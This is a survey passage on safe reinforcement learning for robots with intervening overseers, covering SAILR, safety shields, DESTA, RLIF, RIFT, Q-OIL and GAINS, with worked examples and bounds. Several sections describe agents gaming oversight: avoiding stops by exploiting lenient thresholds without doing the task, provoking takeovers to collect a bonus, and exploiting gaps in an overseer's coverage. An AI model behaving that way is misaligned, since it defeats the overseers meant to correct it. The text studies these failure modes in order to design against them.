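Earlier intervention methods protect the agent during training but, as Wagener and colleagues point out, guarantee nothing once the overseer is gone. SAILR comes with a bound for each period. During training, the probability of an accident is at most

backup policy's estimated accident probability + (η + σ) / (1 − γ)

Here σ accounts for cost estimates that are too low. If the trained agent runs without its overseer, the bound increases by ε divided by the size of the penalty, where ε is the gap between the agent's score and the best possible score in the surrogate problem.

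These bounds are loose. The experiments used γ = 0.99, which multiplies the threshold by 100, so thresholds of 0.08 and 0.2 add 8 and 20 to the bound on a probability that can't exceed 1. A tighter inequality inside the proof still allows accident probabilities of 89% and 95%, even with a perfectly safe backup policy and perfect estimates. The bound becomes informative at a threshold of 0, but then an error of just 0.001 in otherwise valid cost estimates can add about 0.2 to the permitted probability.

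The overseer also reduces what the agent can earn if it would interrupt the best policy. Let P be the (discounted) probability of such an interruption. With a penalty of 1, the trained agent's return is lower than the best policy's by at most

P × (1 + 1 / (1 − γ)) + ε

With γ = 0.99 and rewards of at most 1 per step, the highest possible return is 100. If P is 0.1 and training is perfect, the agent may lose up to 10.1 points.

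In the corridors, the best policy within the limit earns 7 per trip, but an overseer with a threshold of 0.1 keeps the robot in B, where it earns 6. The 1-point loss is that policy's 0.25 probability of choosing A multiplied by the 4 extra points that A brings. A threshold of 0.3 would raise the reward to 10 but break the limit on spills.

A better backup policy can reduce this loss. If a robot's backup policy can only brake, the overseer has to block any action that leaves the robot going too fast to stop, even if it could still steer around the obstacle. Wagener and colleagues prove that the overseer built on the safest possible policy and its exact costs leaves the agent the most freedom of any overseer that achieves the greatest possible safety with a threshold of 0. With that overseer, the loss disappears if the best policy carries no risk. Designers who have several imperfect backup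 policies can combine them by using the lowest cost estimate for each action.

### SAILR in simulation

Wagener and colleagues tested SAILR on two simulated robots. The first earned rewards for moving quickly around a circle with a radius of 5, but it had to stay within 2.5 units of the centre line, so it could never follow the whole circle. The backup policy braked the robot to a halt. Three versions of the overseer predicted costs with a neural network, an accurate physical model and a model with half the robot's true mass. Over ten random seeds, all three versions led to fewer violations during training than CPO, a Lagrangian method and a third constrained method, and the final policies were safer and earned more reward.

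The second robot was HalfCheetah, which had to run while keeping one part of its body between heights of 0.4 and 1. Over eight seeds, SAILR caused orders of magnitude fewer violations during training than the constrained methods and ended with a performance comparable to CPO's. But the overseers differed in how well they prepared the agent to run alone:

- A planner looked 16 steps ahead to find a safe sequence of movements. Agents trained with it were consistently safe after its removal.
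- A simpler overseer looked one step ahead and intervened if the height would leave the range from 0.4 to 0.9. It allowed no violations during training, but agents trained with it were consistently unsafe on their own.

The researchers think the simpler overseer often intervened when the agent had no permitted action left, as on the ramp. Their tests with different penalties support this explanation. Any non-zero penalty taught the agent to be safe when the planner was the overseer, but the penalty had to be relatively large with the simpler overseer. An agent can therefore have a perfect safety record during training entirely because of the overseer.

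SAILR's results also depended on a warning zone added to the cost. For the first robot, the cost began to rise 0.5 units from the boundary and reached a value of 0.5 when the robot was 0.25 units away. When the researchers used the original cost, which was zero until the robot crossed the boundary, only the overseer with the accurate model combined safe training with high rewards. When the overseer's model had the wrong mass, violations accumulated and learning became unstable.

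Daoudi, Robu and colleagues (2023), in *Enhancing Reinforcement Learning Agents with Local Guides*, object that an estimate of the backup policy's costs may not be available in practice. In the circle task, the neural network learned from 10 million state-action pairs spread evenly over everything the robot could do. Collecting such data on a real machine would mean starting it at full speed right beside the boundary. Daoudi and colleagues add that experts can often build a controller for one part of a complex system but not for all of it.

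### Charging the agent for interventions

SAILR aims to train an agent that no longer needs its overseer. Around people, designers may want to keep the overseer permanently, and frequent interventions then become a problem. Thumm, Pelat and Althoff (2023) point out in *Reducing Safety Interventions in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* that emergency braking is uncomfortable for people, strains the hardware and takes time to recover from. While SAILR derives interventions from costs, one of the remedies they tested assigns a cost of 1 to each intervention and limits the total per episode.

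Their overseer is a safety shield that works as follows:

1. At each small time step, the program plans one step of the agent's action followed by a manoeuvre that brings the robot to a full stop.
2. It calculates all the places that the robot and the obstacles could reach in that time.
3. If the two areas don't overlap, the robot takes the step. If they do, the robot carries out the last stopping manoeuvre that passed the check.

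The shield ensures that the robot always has a verified way to stop. Penalizing the agent for interventions doesn't weaken this protection, because the agent can't switch the shield off. The penalty only trains the agent to avoid situations where the shield has to act.

A fixed penalty was hard to set. In a task where a simulated robot had to press buttons, a penalty of 0.01 per intervention didn't change how often the shield intervened. With a penalty of 0.1, the agent learned to put avoiding interventions above everything else, and its task performance collapsed. A limit with an adjustable multiplier avoids this guesswork, but it didn't work reliably either. When a six-jointed robot arm had to reach a target near a moving person, the agent with the limit never learned to perform well with few interventions, even after exhaustive tuning.

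Correcting actions before they triggered the shield worked better. Each of the agent's actions lasted several of the shield's time steps, so a program could check the whole action in advance. If the action might lead to an intervention, one method tried random replacements until one passed, and another moved the target to a safe point nearby. Both methods reduced the shield's interventions from 2.5% of the arm's steps to about 0.25%. Moving the target slightly reduced performance, while random replacement did not. In the Safety Gym tasks, moving the target also sharply reduced interventions, and the agent earned more reward than the one with the limit. Random replacement often failed to find an acceptable action in these tasks.

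The shield could not cover one hazard in Safety Gym, pressing the wrong button. The shield's guarantee depends on a stationary robot being safe, but a button can change from correct to forbidden at the moment of contact, so a robot that has stopped on it may be in violation. Thumm and colleagues therefore left buttons out of the shield. The agent with the cost limit pressed wrong buttons significantly less, because those presses also counted as costs. A written cost can thus cover a danger for which designers have no safe fallback, though the agent can only learn to avoid it.

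The shield also received the exact position of every obstacle, while the agent had only its sensors. In a real building, one obstacle may hide another. A shield without exact positions would have to allow for possible hidden obstacles, so it would intervene more often.

### Charging the overseer

*DESTA* (Mguni, Islam and colleagues, 2023) instead penalises the overseer for intervening. It trains two agents together. A task agent proposes an action to earn rewards, and a safety agent sees the proposal and may replace it with its own action. The safety agent ignores the task reward and tries to minimise the cost of violations plus a fixed penalty c for each intervention.

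In the corridors, replacing A with B prevents an expected cost of 0.2, so the safety agent should intervene if the charge c for intervening is below 0.2. It blocks A at a charge of 0.1 and allows A at 0.3, as with SAILR's thresholds. The charge makes the overseer selective, but also makes it tolerate any danger whose expected cost is below the charge.

DESTA's safety agent learns both when to intervene and what to do, so DESTA doesn't need a backup policy or a model of the environment. However, it has to learn from violations. In one test, the shortest route to a goal crossed a zone where each location had a 50% chance of incurring a cost of 100. The highest possible score for a safe route was 70, and DESTA reached that score faster than CPO and several other algorithms. Mguni and colleagues also made a finished but unsafe policy safe by adding a safety agent to it. In a simulated moon landing,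 they defined a violation only as drifting too far to the side, so a crash inside the permitted zone would not have counted as one.

### The same blind spots every time

An automatic overseer can protect against unlisted dangers only by accident. The glass display in corridor B, for example, has no written cost. With B as the backup policy and a threshold of 0.1, every trip goes through B, either because the agent chooses it or because the overseer imposes it. The robot then breaks glass on 10% of trips, compared with 7.5% under the ordinary cost limit. A person in the corridor would presumably notice the broken glass and start blocking B as well.

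In return, an overseer with fixed estimates makes the same decision whenever the state and action are the same. It doesn't get tired or mislabel an occasional frame, as the overseers in the Atari experiments did, but it does repeat its errors. The overseer whose model used half the robot's mass overestimated its braking by a factor of two on every approach to the boundary. Searching for inconsistent decisions exposed mistaken labels in the Atari experiments, but it would not reveal this error. Overseers that keep learning are less consistent. DESTA's safety agent may allow an action early in training and block it later, and SAILR's designers can choose to update its cost estimates as new data arrive.

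### People and programs on the same task

*Interactive Learning on Safe Navigation in Cluster Dynamic Environments* (Chen, Chen and Yang, 2022) compared human interventions with a hard safety constraint. It is a student course report with only three training runs per method, so it is weak evidence. A simulated robot had to cross either a car park with 50 moving obstacles or an intersection with 30 moving obstacles and four large fixed ones. When the robot proposed an unsafe action, either a safety controller calculated the closest safe action or the simulation paused and a person supplied a replacement. The robot stored these replacements and learned from them.

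After 200 training episodes, the researchers tested each method 30 times in each environment. In the tests that ended in neither success nor a collision, the robot made no progress.

| | Car park: success | Car park: collision | Intersection: success | Intersection: collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safe replacements | 17% | 50% | 57% | 43% |
| Human interventions | 10% | 27% | 47% | 53% |
| Safety controller | 100% | 0% | 97% | 0% |

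The controller was clearly better, while the researchers found no statistically significant difference between human interventions and ordinary training. They suspect this result reflects chance, variation in the human responses and a difference in what the person and the robot could see. The person saw the whole scene, including the goal, while the robot saw only the three nearest obstacles. Situations that called for different advice could therefore look the same to the robot, making sensible advice seem inconsistent. In a smaller test where the robot saw only the nearest obstacle, human interventions raised the success rate from 30% to 50%, but the researchers tested each method only ten times.

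The people also usually steered the robot towards the goal as fast as possible, often at maximum acceleration, whereas the controller changed each action only as much as safety required. The people didn't decide when to intervene, because the simulation prompted them when it detected an unsafe action. The experiment therefore compares two sources of safe actions. Comparing a person's judgement of danger with a written rule would require a hazard that the rule omits, such as the glass display, and a person who is free to step in at any time.

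## Stops that do not specify the task: the lunar lander experiments

The Twizy earned a reward for driving forward, so its safety driver only had to deal with danger. Some tasks have no convenient reward. For instance, it is hard to write a program that recognises a properly unfolded cloth, but a person can easily see when a robot is pulling the cloth the wrong way. If the person steps in whenever that happens, the interventions might be enough to teach the robot the whole task.

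### Learning from interventions alone

*RLIF* (Luo, Dong and colleagues, 2023) trained agents without a task reward. Its method, reinforcement learning via intervention feedback, gives the agent a reward of −1 for the step just before a person intervenes and 0 for every other step. The person can take over for a few steps, as often as necessary. An ordinary learning algorithm uses all the recorded steps, including the person's, to find a policy that minimizes interventions.

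A common alternative, HG-DAgger, trains the robot to imitate what the person did after taking over, which works well only if the corrections are good. Luo and colleagues describe a safety driver who slams on the brakes just before a collision. A car trained to imitate this driver learns to brake hard at the last moment, while one trained with RLIF learns not to get so close. With a discount factor of 0.99, an intervention 20 steps away still counts for 82% of its full penalty, so the agent has a reason to change course early.

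In most of the experiments, a program acted as the overseer. The researchers varied its skill at the task, measured on a scale where a reference expert scores 100. The table shows the agents' final scores for turning a pen with a robot hand, walking on two legs and hopping on one. For the pen, the score is the percentage of successful attempts.

| Task | Overseer's own score | RLIF | RLIF with random interventions | HG-DAgger |
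|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pen | 90 | 88 | 43 | 73 |
| Pen | 10 | 64 | 28 | 29 |
| Walking | 110 | 109 | 107 | 54 |
| Walking | 20 | 103 | 19 | 12 |
| Hopping | 110 | 109 | 94 | 80 |
| Hopping | 15 | 108 | 75 | 25 |

Agents trained with RLIF could become far better than their overseers, while agents trained with HG-DAgger performed much worse when the overseers were worse. But with the best overseer in the walking task, a version of HG-DAgger with frequent random interventions outscored RLIF, reaching 113.

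Luo and colleagues also had a person oversee a real robot arm. In about 20 minutes, including resets, the arm learned to fit a peg into a hole with a tolerance of 1.5 mm, and it succeeded in all 20 test attempts. In the cloth task, it succeeded in 95% of attempts.

### What the overseer has to know

Random interventions usually worked much less well, so the timing must carry information. Luo and colleagues assume that people are more likely to intervene when the agent's action is a poor one. If Q(s, a) is the overseer's estimate of the future task reward after action a in state s, their simulated overseer intervenes

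- with probability β if Q(s, overseer's action) > Q(s, agent's action) + δ
- with probability 1 − β otherwise

β is close to 1, for example 0.95, and δ is the overseer's tolerance for mistakes. The experiments used a relative version of this rule, in which the agent's action had to be worth less than about 97% of the overseer's.

An overseer can therefore be good at judging actions but bad at choosing them. Judgement mattered more than skill. In the walking task, an overseer with a skill of 20 and good judgement trained agents to a score of 103. An overseer with a skill of 110 but judgement learned from a very poor walker trained agents to an average of only 79, with large differences between runs.

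The agents therefore learned from the task reward indirectly. The overseer judged every action by its effect on future reward, so the pattern of interventions reflected the whole task. The agents also started with recorded demonstrations, 10 for walking and 50 for each of the other tasks, all labelled with a reward of 0. Since nobody had intervened in these recordings, the learning algorithm would have treated behaviour that resembled them as safe. That may be why the hopping robot still performed decently when the interventions were random.

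Luo and colleagues prove a bound that shows how much depends on the overseer's tolerance. The trained policy's return falls short of the best possible one by at most

(shortfall of the overseer's own policy or the policy behind its judgement, whichever is smaller) + δε / (1 − γ)

Here ε is how often the trained policy's actions differ from those of these two policies. With γ = 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, the highest possible return is 100. If the policies differ on half of all steps, a tolerance of 0.1 adds 5 points to the bound, while a tolerance of 2 adds 100 points, so the bound guarantees nothing. An overseer who steps in only to prevent serious harm has a high tolerance for everything else.

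### The geometry of avoiding stops

In *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*, Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026) work out what an agent can learn from such an overseer's emergency stops, which don't show the agent what to do instead.

Suppose the corridor robot can also wait at its starting point for a reward of 0, and an overseer stops it whenever a load begins to slide. This happens on one trip in five through corridor A and never in corridor B. A robot that only tries to avoid stops will give up corridor A, but it has no reason to prefer corridor B to waiting.

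To generalise this example, Pronovost and colleagues describe each policy by its occupancy measure. This is the fraction of its time that the agent spends taking each action in each state, with later steps counting for less:

d(s, a) = (1 − γ) × the sum over all steps t of γᵗ × (probability of being in state s and taking action a at step t)

The factor 1 − γ makes the fractions add up to 1. The corridor robot makes only one decision per episode, so its occupancy measure consists of three numbers, the shares of A, B and waiting. Plotted as points, the possible combinations form a triangle. Its corners are the policies that always make the same choice, and every other point is a mixture of them. With more states and actions, the triangle becomes a polytope, a shape with flat sides in any number of dimensions. The polytope is an idealisation because it assumes the agent can use any policy, including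 random ones, while a neural network can represent only some of them.

The overall rate of stops is the sum of φ(s, a) × d(s, a) over all states and actions, where φ(s, a) is the probability that the overseer stops action a in state s. For the corridor robot, this is 0.2 times the share of A. The rate is linear in d, so the points of the polytope where it is lowest form a face, which can be a corner, an edge or a flat side. For the corridor robot, this face is the edge between "always B" and "always wait".

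A different overseer would leave a different face:

| What the overseer stops | Policies with the fewest stops | Reward of the best and worst of these |
|---|---|---|
| Sliding loads | Any mixture of B and waiting | 6 and 0 |
| Sliding loads and waiting | Always B | 6 and 6 |

Pronovost and colleagues measure how informative an overseer is by the gap in true reward between the best and worst policies on this face. A smaller gap means the stops reveal more about the task. If the gap is 0, a robot that avoids stops does the task as well as is possible with so few stops. The first overseer's gap is 6, so a robot can have a perfect safety record without ever delivering anything.

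### Stops as a constraint with a limit of zero

If at least one policy never triggers a stop, the lowest possible rate is zero. Pronovost and colleagues prove that the face then contains exactly the policies that avoid certain actions. Some of these actions can trigger a stop directly, while others don't trigger one themselves but make a later stop unavoidable.

Removing these actions, and the states they lead to, leaves a smaller decision process in which the agent can take any available action. Avoiding stops is the same as solving a constrained problem in which the cost of an action is its probability of being stopped and the cost limit is zero. The overseer never writes this cost function down, so the agent has to infer it from the stops.

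The result requires a policy that is never stopped. If the overseer also stops one trip in a hundred through corridor B by mistake, waiting is the only such policy. If the overseer also stops robots that are waiting, no such policy exists. A lowest face still exists, but the agent can no longer treat the problem as a list of forbidden actions.

Unlike RLIF, a constrained Markov decision process also has a reward to maximise within the constraint. The algorithms in these experiments add a small bonus for randomness to encourage exploration. Pronovost and colleagues show that, as this bonus shrinks towards zero, RLIF amounts to solving the smaller decision process with a reward of zero everywhere. The permitted policies then differ only in their bonus, so the corridor robot takes B half the time and waits the other half, for an average reward of 3.

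No fixed rule for choosing among the permitted policies can always be right. If a face contains more than one policy, then whichever one the rule selects, some reward function makes another policy on that face better. The missing information about the task must therefore come from another source.

### Staying close to a prior policy

Pronovost and colleagues get this information from a prior policy, which the agent had before the interventions began. Engineers might obtain one by training a network to imitate demonstrations. The prior policy doesn't have to be good, but it should reflect something about the task.

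Their method, residual intervention fine-tuning (RIFT), gives the agent −1 for each stop and 0 otherwise, but also penalises it for behaving differently from the prior policy. At each step, the agent tries to maximise

−φ(s, a) − ω × (divergence of the agent's policy from the prior policy)

The divergence is the Kullback–Leibler divergence that CPO uses to limit its updates, and ω sets how strongly the prior policy holds the agent back. If there is only one decision per episode, the best policy has a simple form. The probability of each action is proportional to

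(its probability under the prior policy) × exp(−φ / ω)

Suppose the corridor robot's prior policy takes A on 60% of trips, takes B on 30% and waits on 10%.

| | A | B | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior policy | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| RIFT with ω = 0.1 | 17% | 62% | 21% |
| RIFT with ω close to 0 | 0% | 75% | 25% |
| RLIF with almost no bonus for randomness | 0% | 50% | 50% |

The stops remove A, and the robot then divides its time between B and waiting according to the prior policy's preference for B. With ω close to 0, RIFT earns an average of 4.5, compared with 3 for RLIF. Pronovost and colleagues tested their finished agents without random choice. In the corridors, a robot tested this way would always take its most probable action, so the RIFT robot would always take B, while the RLIF robot's two options would be tied.

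For any ω above 0, RIFT's target policy never leads to more stops than the prior policy, and it leads to fewer unless the prior policy already has as few as possible. This guarantee does not cover performance on the task. In the example, the prior policy earns a reward of 7.8 per trip because it often takes corridor A, so RIFT makes the robot safer but reduces its reward.

The Twizy learned from the loss of future reward alone, but RIFT has to treat stops differently. When Pronovost and colleagues treated a stop as the end of all future reward, the agents learned to avoid stops even without a penalty. This effect overwhelmed the prior policy, and the success rate collapsed. RIFT therefore ends the episode at a stop but estimates future reward as if the episode had continued.

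### The lunar lander

The main experiments used a standard simulation in which an agent fires a spacecraft's engines to set it down on a landing pad. A score of 200 or more counts as a success. Pronovost and colleagues first trained an expert with the true reward, then trained prior policies of varying ability to imitate it. They ran RLIF by setting ω = 0 in the same program. This version received only stops, whereas the overseers in the original RLIF experiments also took over and steered the agent to better states.

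In one set of tests, a program stopped the craft if it was descending too fast close to the ground. Both methods learned to avoid stops, but the RLIF agent did so by staying too high to trigger the rule, while the RIFT agent landed. RLIF's behaviour also varied a lot between training runs, as expected if many policies satisfy the objective equally well.

In other tests, the overseer compared actions by their expected future reward, much like the overseer in the original RLIF experiments. It stopped the agent if the agent's action was worse than the expert's by more than a threshold, B. This threshold was 5 points for the least informative overseer, 3 for the middle one and 1 for the most informative.

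These thresholds allow large total losses, even though they seem strict for a task with a passing score of 200. With a threshold of 5, an agent that loses just under 5 points at every step never triggers a stop. Since this task uses a discount factor of 0.99, the agent's total discounted loss can approach 5 / (1 − 0.99) = 500 points. The limits for thresholds of 3 and 1 are 300 and 100. The comparison with 200 is rough because the passing score isn't discounted, but an agent could evidently avoid being stopped by the more tolerant overseers without ever landing.

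RIFT did better than RLIF across these settings, most clearly when the stops were uninformative and the prior policy was good. In two further tests, when the stops had no delays or errors, RIFT landed in 99% of attempts in both, while RLIF landed in 62% in one and 66% in the other. RIFT also did much better when the researchers delayed the stops or added errors to them.

The results were similar with HalfCheetah, the two-legged running robot, and with a robot that has to walk over uneven ground. The RLIF version of HalfCheetah bounced up and down and moved forward slowly, while the RIFT version ran faster. Values of ω within a factor of about 10 of the best one worked nearly as well.

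Pronovost and colleagues also trained a prior policy from scratch using only the stops. This policy succeeded in almost half of its attempts, but RIFT barely improved it because it contained no information that the stops didn't already provide. When they made the descent rule so strict that it stopped some of the expert's own landings, RIFT agents learned to come down more slowly than either the expert or the prior policy, and some circled back for a second attempt if the first failed. The prior policy therefore guided the agents without limiting them to its own behavior.

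However, a prior policy doesn't make up for a hazard that the stopping rule omits. When a rule stopped the craft only for its horizontal movement, some RIFT agents crashed into the ground.

Pronovost and colleagues acknowledge that all the overseers were programs. They argue that this let them control how informative the stops were, which would be difficult with people. The prior policies had also learned from the same expert that provided the reward-based stops, so the policies and the stops reflected the same standard for a good landing. A prior policy trained on other people's demonstrations might reflect a different standard.

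### Stops against comparisons

Another option is to ask the overseer for a different kind of feedback. Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, study agents that try to infer the overseer's reward function. They assume the reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as distance to a goal or contact with lava, and compare which weights remain possible after different kinds of feedback.

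Larian and colleagues interpret a stop as a preference for staying where the agent stopped over continuing on its path. In a comparison, a person chooses between any two paths. They prove that even with unlimited feedback, stops leave a strictly larger set of possible reward functions than comparisons do. A stop gives information only about the features on the path the agent was taking, while a person making a comparison can compare that path with a completely different one.

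In the corridor example, a stop in A shows that continuing with a sliding load is worse than standing still, but not whether delivering through B is better than waiting at the start. A single comparison of the last two options would answer that question.

The overseer's decision not to stop a trip through B might also be informative, but it could equally mean that the overseer wants the trip to continue or that the overseer saw nothing dangerous. An agent can't tell which without knowing whether the overseer's job is to guard against harm or to get the parcels delivered.

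With only five examples of each kind in a small grid world, stops again ruled out the fewest possibilities. Demonstrations ruled out the most, because each one shows that many alternative actions were no better.

When Larian and colleagues chose the feedback at random in a grid world with lava, however, agents that learned from stops performed better than those that learned from comparisons. The stops clustered where an agent was about to enter lava, by far the most heavily weighted feature, while the two randomly chosen paths in a comparison rarely differed in whether they touched it. Stops can therefore teach an agent efficiently about one serious danger, even though they reveal less about everything else.

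### When people step in

The simulated overseers in these experiments judged one action at a time. In *Q-OIL*, Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026) checked whether people do the same. They had eight people supervise a simulated robot arm as it learned three tasks, producing 24 training runs and about 200,000 recorded steps. They trained a separate expert on each task to estimate how good each action was.

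The moments just before an intervention differed from others in that the robot had stopped making progress over the preceding steps. Its actions at those moments were hardly worse than at other times. Teegavarapu and colleagues used this finding to build a new model of the overseer and tested it on held-out data.

| Model of the overseer | Predicted interventions that occurred | Actual interventions predicted |
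|---|---|---|
| Random, at the human rate | 8% | 8% |
| Steps in after a bad action | 11% | 45% |
| Steps in when progress stalls | 18% | 61% |

The new model is better, but more than four in five of the interventions it predicted never happened. It also ranked six learning algorithms in the same order as tests with real people did, while the other two models did not.

This finding has mixed implications for RLIF. If people step in after a long stall, the penalized step may not be the one that caused the problem. But someone who loses patience with a stalled robot would also intervene when a lunar lander hovers or a delivery robot waits at the start, and such interventions give more information about the task than purely protective ones.

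The participants, however, were trying to help a robot finish a task that involved no particular danger, and they intervened when it was failing or making too little progress. A safety driver told to prevent accidents may behave quite differently.

The study also confirmed that people's corrections are often poor. When people took over, their actions led to routes that took on average 3.16 times as long as the best available one, compared with 1.91 times for demonstrations. In 30% of takeovers, the robot ended up further from its goal.

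### A bonus for being corrected

Teegavarapu and colleagues keep the task reward, which is 1 for success and 0 otherwise. Their method, Q-OIL, adds a small bonus for every step that a person controls, whereas RLIF penalises the step before an intervention. The bonus encourages the agent to try what the person did without having to copy it exactly.

The agent could learn to get into trouble so that the person takes over. If the bonus is 0.5 per step, the discount factor is 0.9 and a takeover lasts ten steps, the takeover is worth about 3.3 points to the agent, more than the 1 point for finishing the task. Q-OIL avoids this by using two estimates of future reward. The first includes only the task reward. The second adds the bonus for the current step but takes its estimate of everything afterwards from the first. The bonus therefore makes the person's actions more attractive but adds nothing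 to the value of the steps that led to the takeover. With a single estimate instead, performance fell as the bonus grew.

Four people then supervised six learning methods on two simulated tasks. Q-OIL learned fastest, while RLIF failed to learn within the 8,000 to 12,000 steps available. A method called HIL also failed even though it had a task reward, so RLIF's lack of one can't be the whole explanation. RLIF had learned peg insertion in about 20 minutes with a real operator, so its success seems to depend on the task, the operator or both.

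Teegavarapu and colleagues compared Q-OIL with a method that combined the task reward with imitation of the corrections, on two real tasks that required two robot arms. Q-OIL put a bottle into the side pocket of a backpack in 50% of attempts, compared with 0% for the other method. It poured coffee beans from a test tube into a beaker in 70% of attempts, compared with 30% for the other method, but each method had only ten attempts at the coffee task.

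### Supplying the missing task

A task reward can be crude if stops already rule out the dangerous actions. In the corridors, any reward that makes a delivery better than waiting leads the robot to choose B, because A is ruled out. In Q-OIL, the reward only requires recognising success, and the researchers trained a classifier to do this for one of the tasks.

But an agent trained on a task reward can also raise its score by exploiting gaps in the overseer's coverage, as the Road Runner agent did. A RIFT agent has no score to raise, so it should behave dangerously where the overseer doesn't intervene only if the prior policy already made that behaviour likely. None of these experiments tested this difference between the two approaches.

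A prior policy can be easier to obtain than a reward because it requires only examples of the task, but the agent inherits the prior policy's preferences, including bad ones. Suppose the corridor robot's prior policy takes A on 98% of trips, takes B on 0.5% and waits on 1.5%. With A removed, the robot waits three times as often as it delivers. Its average reward is 1.5, half of what RLIF earns without any prior policy. This happens because the original robot delivered on almost every trip, but nearly always through the corridor that the overseer wouldn't allow.

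## Stops that come late or not at all: inconsistency among robot operators

The program that oversaw the lunar lander normally checked its rule at every step and applied it the same way every time. A person watching a robot arm reacts late, looks away for a moment, or stops something today that they allowed yesterday. An agent that learns from the timing of interventions, as in RLIF, may then be penalized for the wrong action, for a harmless one, or not at all.

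### The same videos, five times over

In *GAINS* (2026), Zhang, Zhao and colleagues measured how much the timing of operators' interventions varies. They collected 100 videos of π0, a general-purpose model for controlling robots, failing at 52 manipulation tasks. Two operators watched every video five times and marked when they would have intervened.

For both operators, more than half of the interventions differed in timing by over 10 frames, or a third of a second at 30 frames per second. The second operator was less consistent, with differences of 20 to 50 frames in 39% of cases and more than 100 frames, or over 3.3 seconds, in 13%.

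A late stop penalizes the mistake less because the agent discounts later penalties. Zhang and colleagues use a discount factor of 0.97. If a robot chose a new action in every frame, a mistake 10 frames before the intervention would still carry 74% of the penalty, while one 100 frames before it would carry only 5%. The penalty would then count mostly against the actions the robot took in between.

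Two people are too few to show how much operators vary. By the second viewing they also knew how each video would end, which a live operator wouldn't know, so timing on a real robot may well be worse. Every video showed a failure, so the test provides little evidence about false alarms.

### How many misses a robot can learn from

The corridors show how much inconsistency it takes to change what a robot learns. Suppose the managers want the robot to stay out of corridor A, and the overseer is supposed to stop every trip there. The overseer actually stops a trip through A with probability q. A stop costs the robot its delivery and a penalty P, while a trip that the overseer misses still pays 10. The average reward for choosing A is

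10(1 − q) − Pq = 10 − q(10 + P)

Corridor B gives a reward of 6, so the robot learns to prefer B if q > 4 / (10 + P). The overseer has to catch more than 40% of the trips through A if there is no penalty, and more than 20% if the penalty is 10.

If the overseer also stops trips through B by mistake, with probability f, corridor B is worth 6 − f(6 + P). With q = 0.5 and P = 10, A is worth 0 and B is worth 6 − 16f, so false alarms make A the better choice only if they affect more than 37.5% of trips through B.

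A late stop can cause both errors at once. If the overseer reacts to a trip through A only after the robot has started its next trip, through B, the result is a miss in A and a false alarm in B.

Raising the penalty makes up for misses, but it can also make the robot stay put because of false alarms. With P = 100 and q = 0.5, B remains better than A until false alarms reach 48%. If the robot can also wait at its starting point for a reward of 0, however, waiting becomes the best choice once false alarms exceed 5.7%.

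### Learning a range of outcomes

RLIF estimates the average return of each action. Zhang and colleagues argue that this average hides too much when the same action sometimes leads to success and sometimes to an intervention. Their method, GAINS, estimates the whole distribution of returns instead.

The agent gets 10 points for completing the task and loses 1 on the step just before a person intervenes. In simulation, it also loses 1 for breaking a written safety rule, such as by leaving its workspace, moving too fast or colliding with itself. The two penalties are equal, but a safety violation also ends the episode, so the agent can no longer earn the 10 points, whereas it can still finish the task after an intervention.

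GAINS trains two critics, which are networks that estimate future reward. Each critic predicts 25 quantiles of the return for every action. A quantile at level τ is the value that the return falls below with probability τ. During training, the program compares each quantile with a target, which is the reward just received plus a discounted estimate of what follows. It multiplies the error by τ if the quantile was too low and by 1 − τ if it was too high. For the 10% quantile, an overestimate counts nine times as much as an underestimate. This pushes the quantile down until only about a tenth of outcomes are worse. GAINS also drops the two highest of the 50 target values to counter overoptimism.

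The robot then chooses its actions cautiously:

1. The policy proposes several candidate actions.
2. The critics estimate the distribution of returns for each one.
3. The program averages only the lower quantiles, up to the 50% or 70% level depending on the task, and the robot takes the action with the highest result.

Suppose one action returns 10 or −1 with equal probability, while another always returns 4. The first has the higher average, 4.5, but a robot that considers only the worse half of outcomes compares −1 with 4 and chooses the second.

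In the corridor example, this caution works like a higher penalty. If the robot judges each corridor by the worst half of its trips and P is 10, it prefers B once the overseer catches more than 10% of trips through A, instead of 20%. With ordinary averages, the same result would need a penalty of 30. With P still at 10 and q = 0.5, false alarms in B would have to reach 50% to cancel its advantage, compared with 37.5% under ordinary averages. The rule makes the robot more reluctant to do anything that often draws an intervention, whatever the operator's reason.

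Too much caution slows learning. In a cube-pickup task, the success rate after 4,000 steps was 10% lower with only the lowest 10% of the distribution than with the lowest 70%. Using the lowest 90% also worked less well than using 70%, because the large reward for success then outweighed the small penalties.

### Tests in simulation and on two robots

Zhang and colleagues built four simulated tasks: picking up a cube, opening a cabinet, arranging boxes and straightening a rope. People decided when to intervene, but programs trained for each task supplied the corrections. This kept the quality of the corrections constant. Each method had three training runs, and each evaluation consisted of 100 unassisted attempts.

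The competing methods use interventions differently. HIL-SERL learns from a task reward and stores people's corrections as experience, but does not penalize the intervention itself. AWAC imitates actions that turned out well. Sirius weights recorded actions according to when people stepped in. For a fair comparison, the researchers also gave RLIF the task reward and the safety penalty.

GAINS arranged the boxes in 94% of attempts. Zhang and colleagues report that it led RLIF by 44%, HIL-SERL by 67%, AWAC by 63% and Sirius by 75%. It also did clearly better with the rope, but AWAC matched it on the cube and the cabinet. When the researchers disturbed the robots partway through the tasks, GAINS recovered in 80.3% of attempts on average, 43% ahead of HIL-SERL.

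RLIF's lead over HIL-SERL on the boxes suggests that even badly timed interventions are worth learning from. But RLIF needed the added task reward. In its original form, without that reward, it kept up for the first 3,000 steps of the cabinet task and then deteriorated, because the agent was mainly learning to avoid interventions.

On real robot arms, GAINS learned to pick up a spoon and to insert a USB plug. Both tasks started with 20 demonstrations, and success rates passed 90% within 35 to 60 minutes. RLIF did poorly with the plug. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to late or inaccurate interventions, since the operator's view was partly blocked and the task required great precision. Each method had three runs, and the success rate covered only the latest ten training episodes, so these figures rest on few attempts. Any episode with human help counted as a failure.

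It is harder to say how much of the improvement comes from coping with inconsistency. Removing parts of GAINS in the box task gave the following results.

| Change | Success rate | Safety violations in training |
|---|---|---|
| Choose actions without the cautious rule | 13.4% lower | 28 more on average |
| Keep the usual limit on the influence of large errors | 30.7% lower | Fewer |

The usual limit slows learning from the rare 10-point reward, so the larger of these two effects has little to do with the timing of interventions. Replacing the distribution of returns with a single average also clearly lowered the success rate, but rare successes spread out the returns even when the operator is perfectly consistent. A comparison with perfectly timed interventions would separate the effect of inconsistent timing from that of rare successes. The results may also be biased in the box and rope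 tasks, where GAINS led most clearly, because the programs that supplied the corrections had themselves learned with GAINS, though every method received the same help.

### Adding errors on purpose

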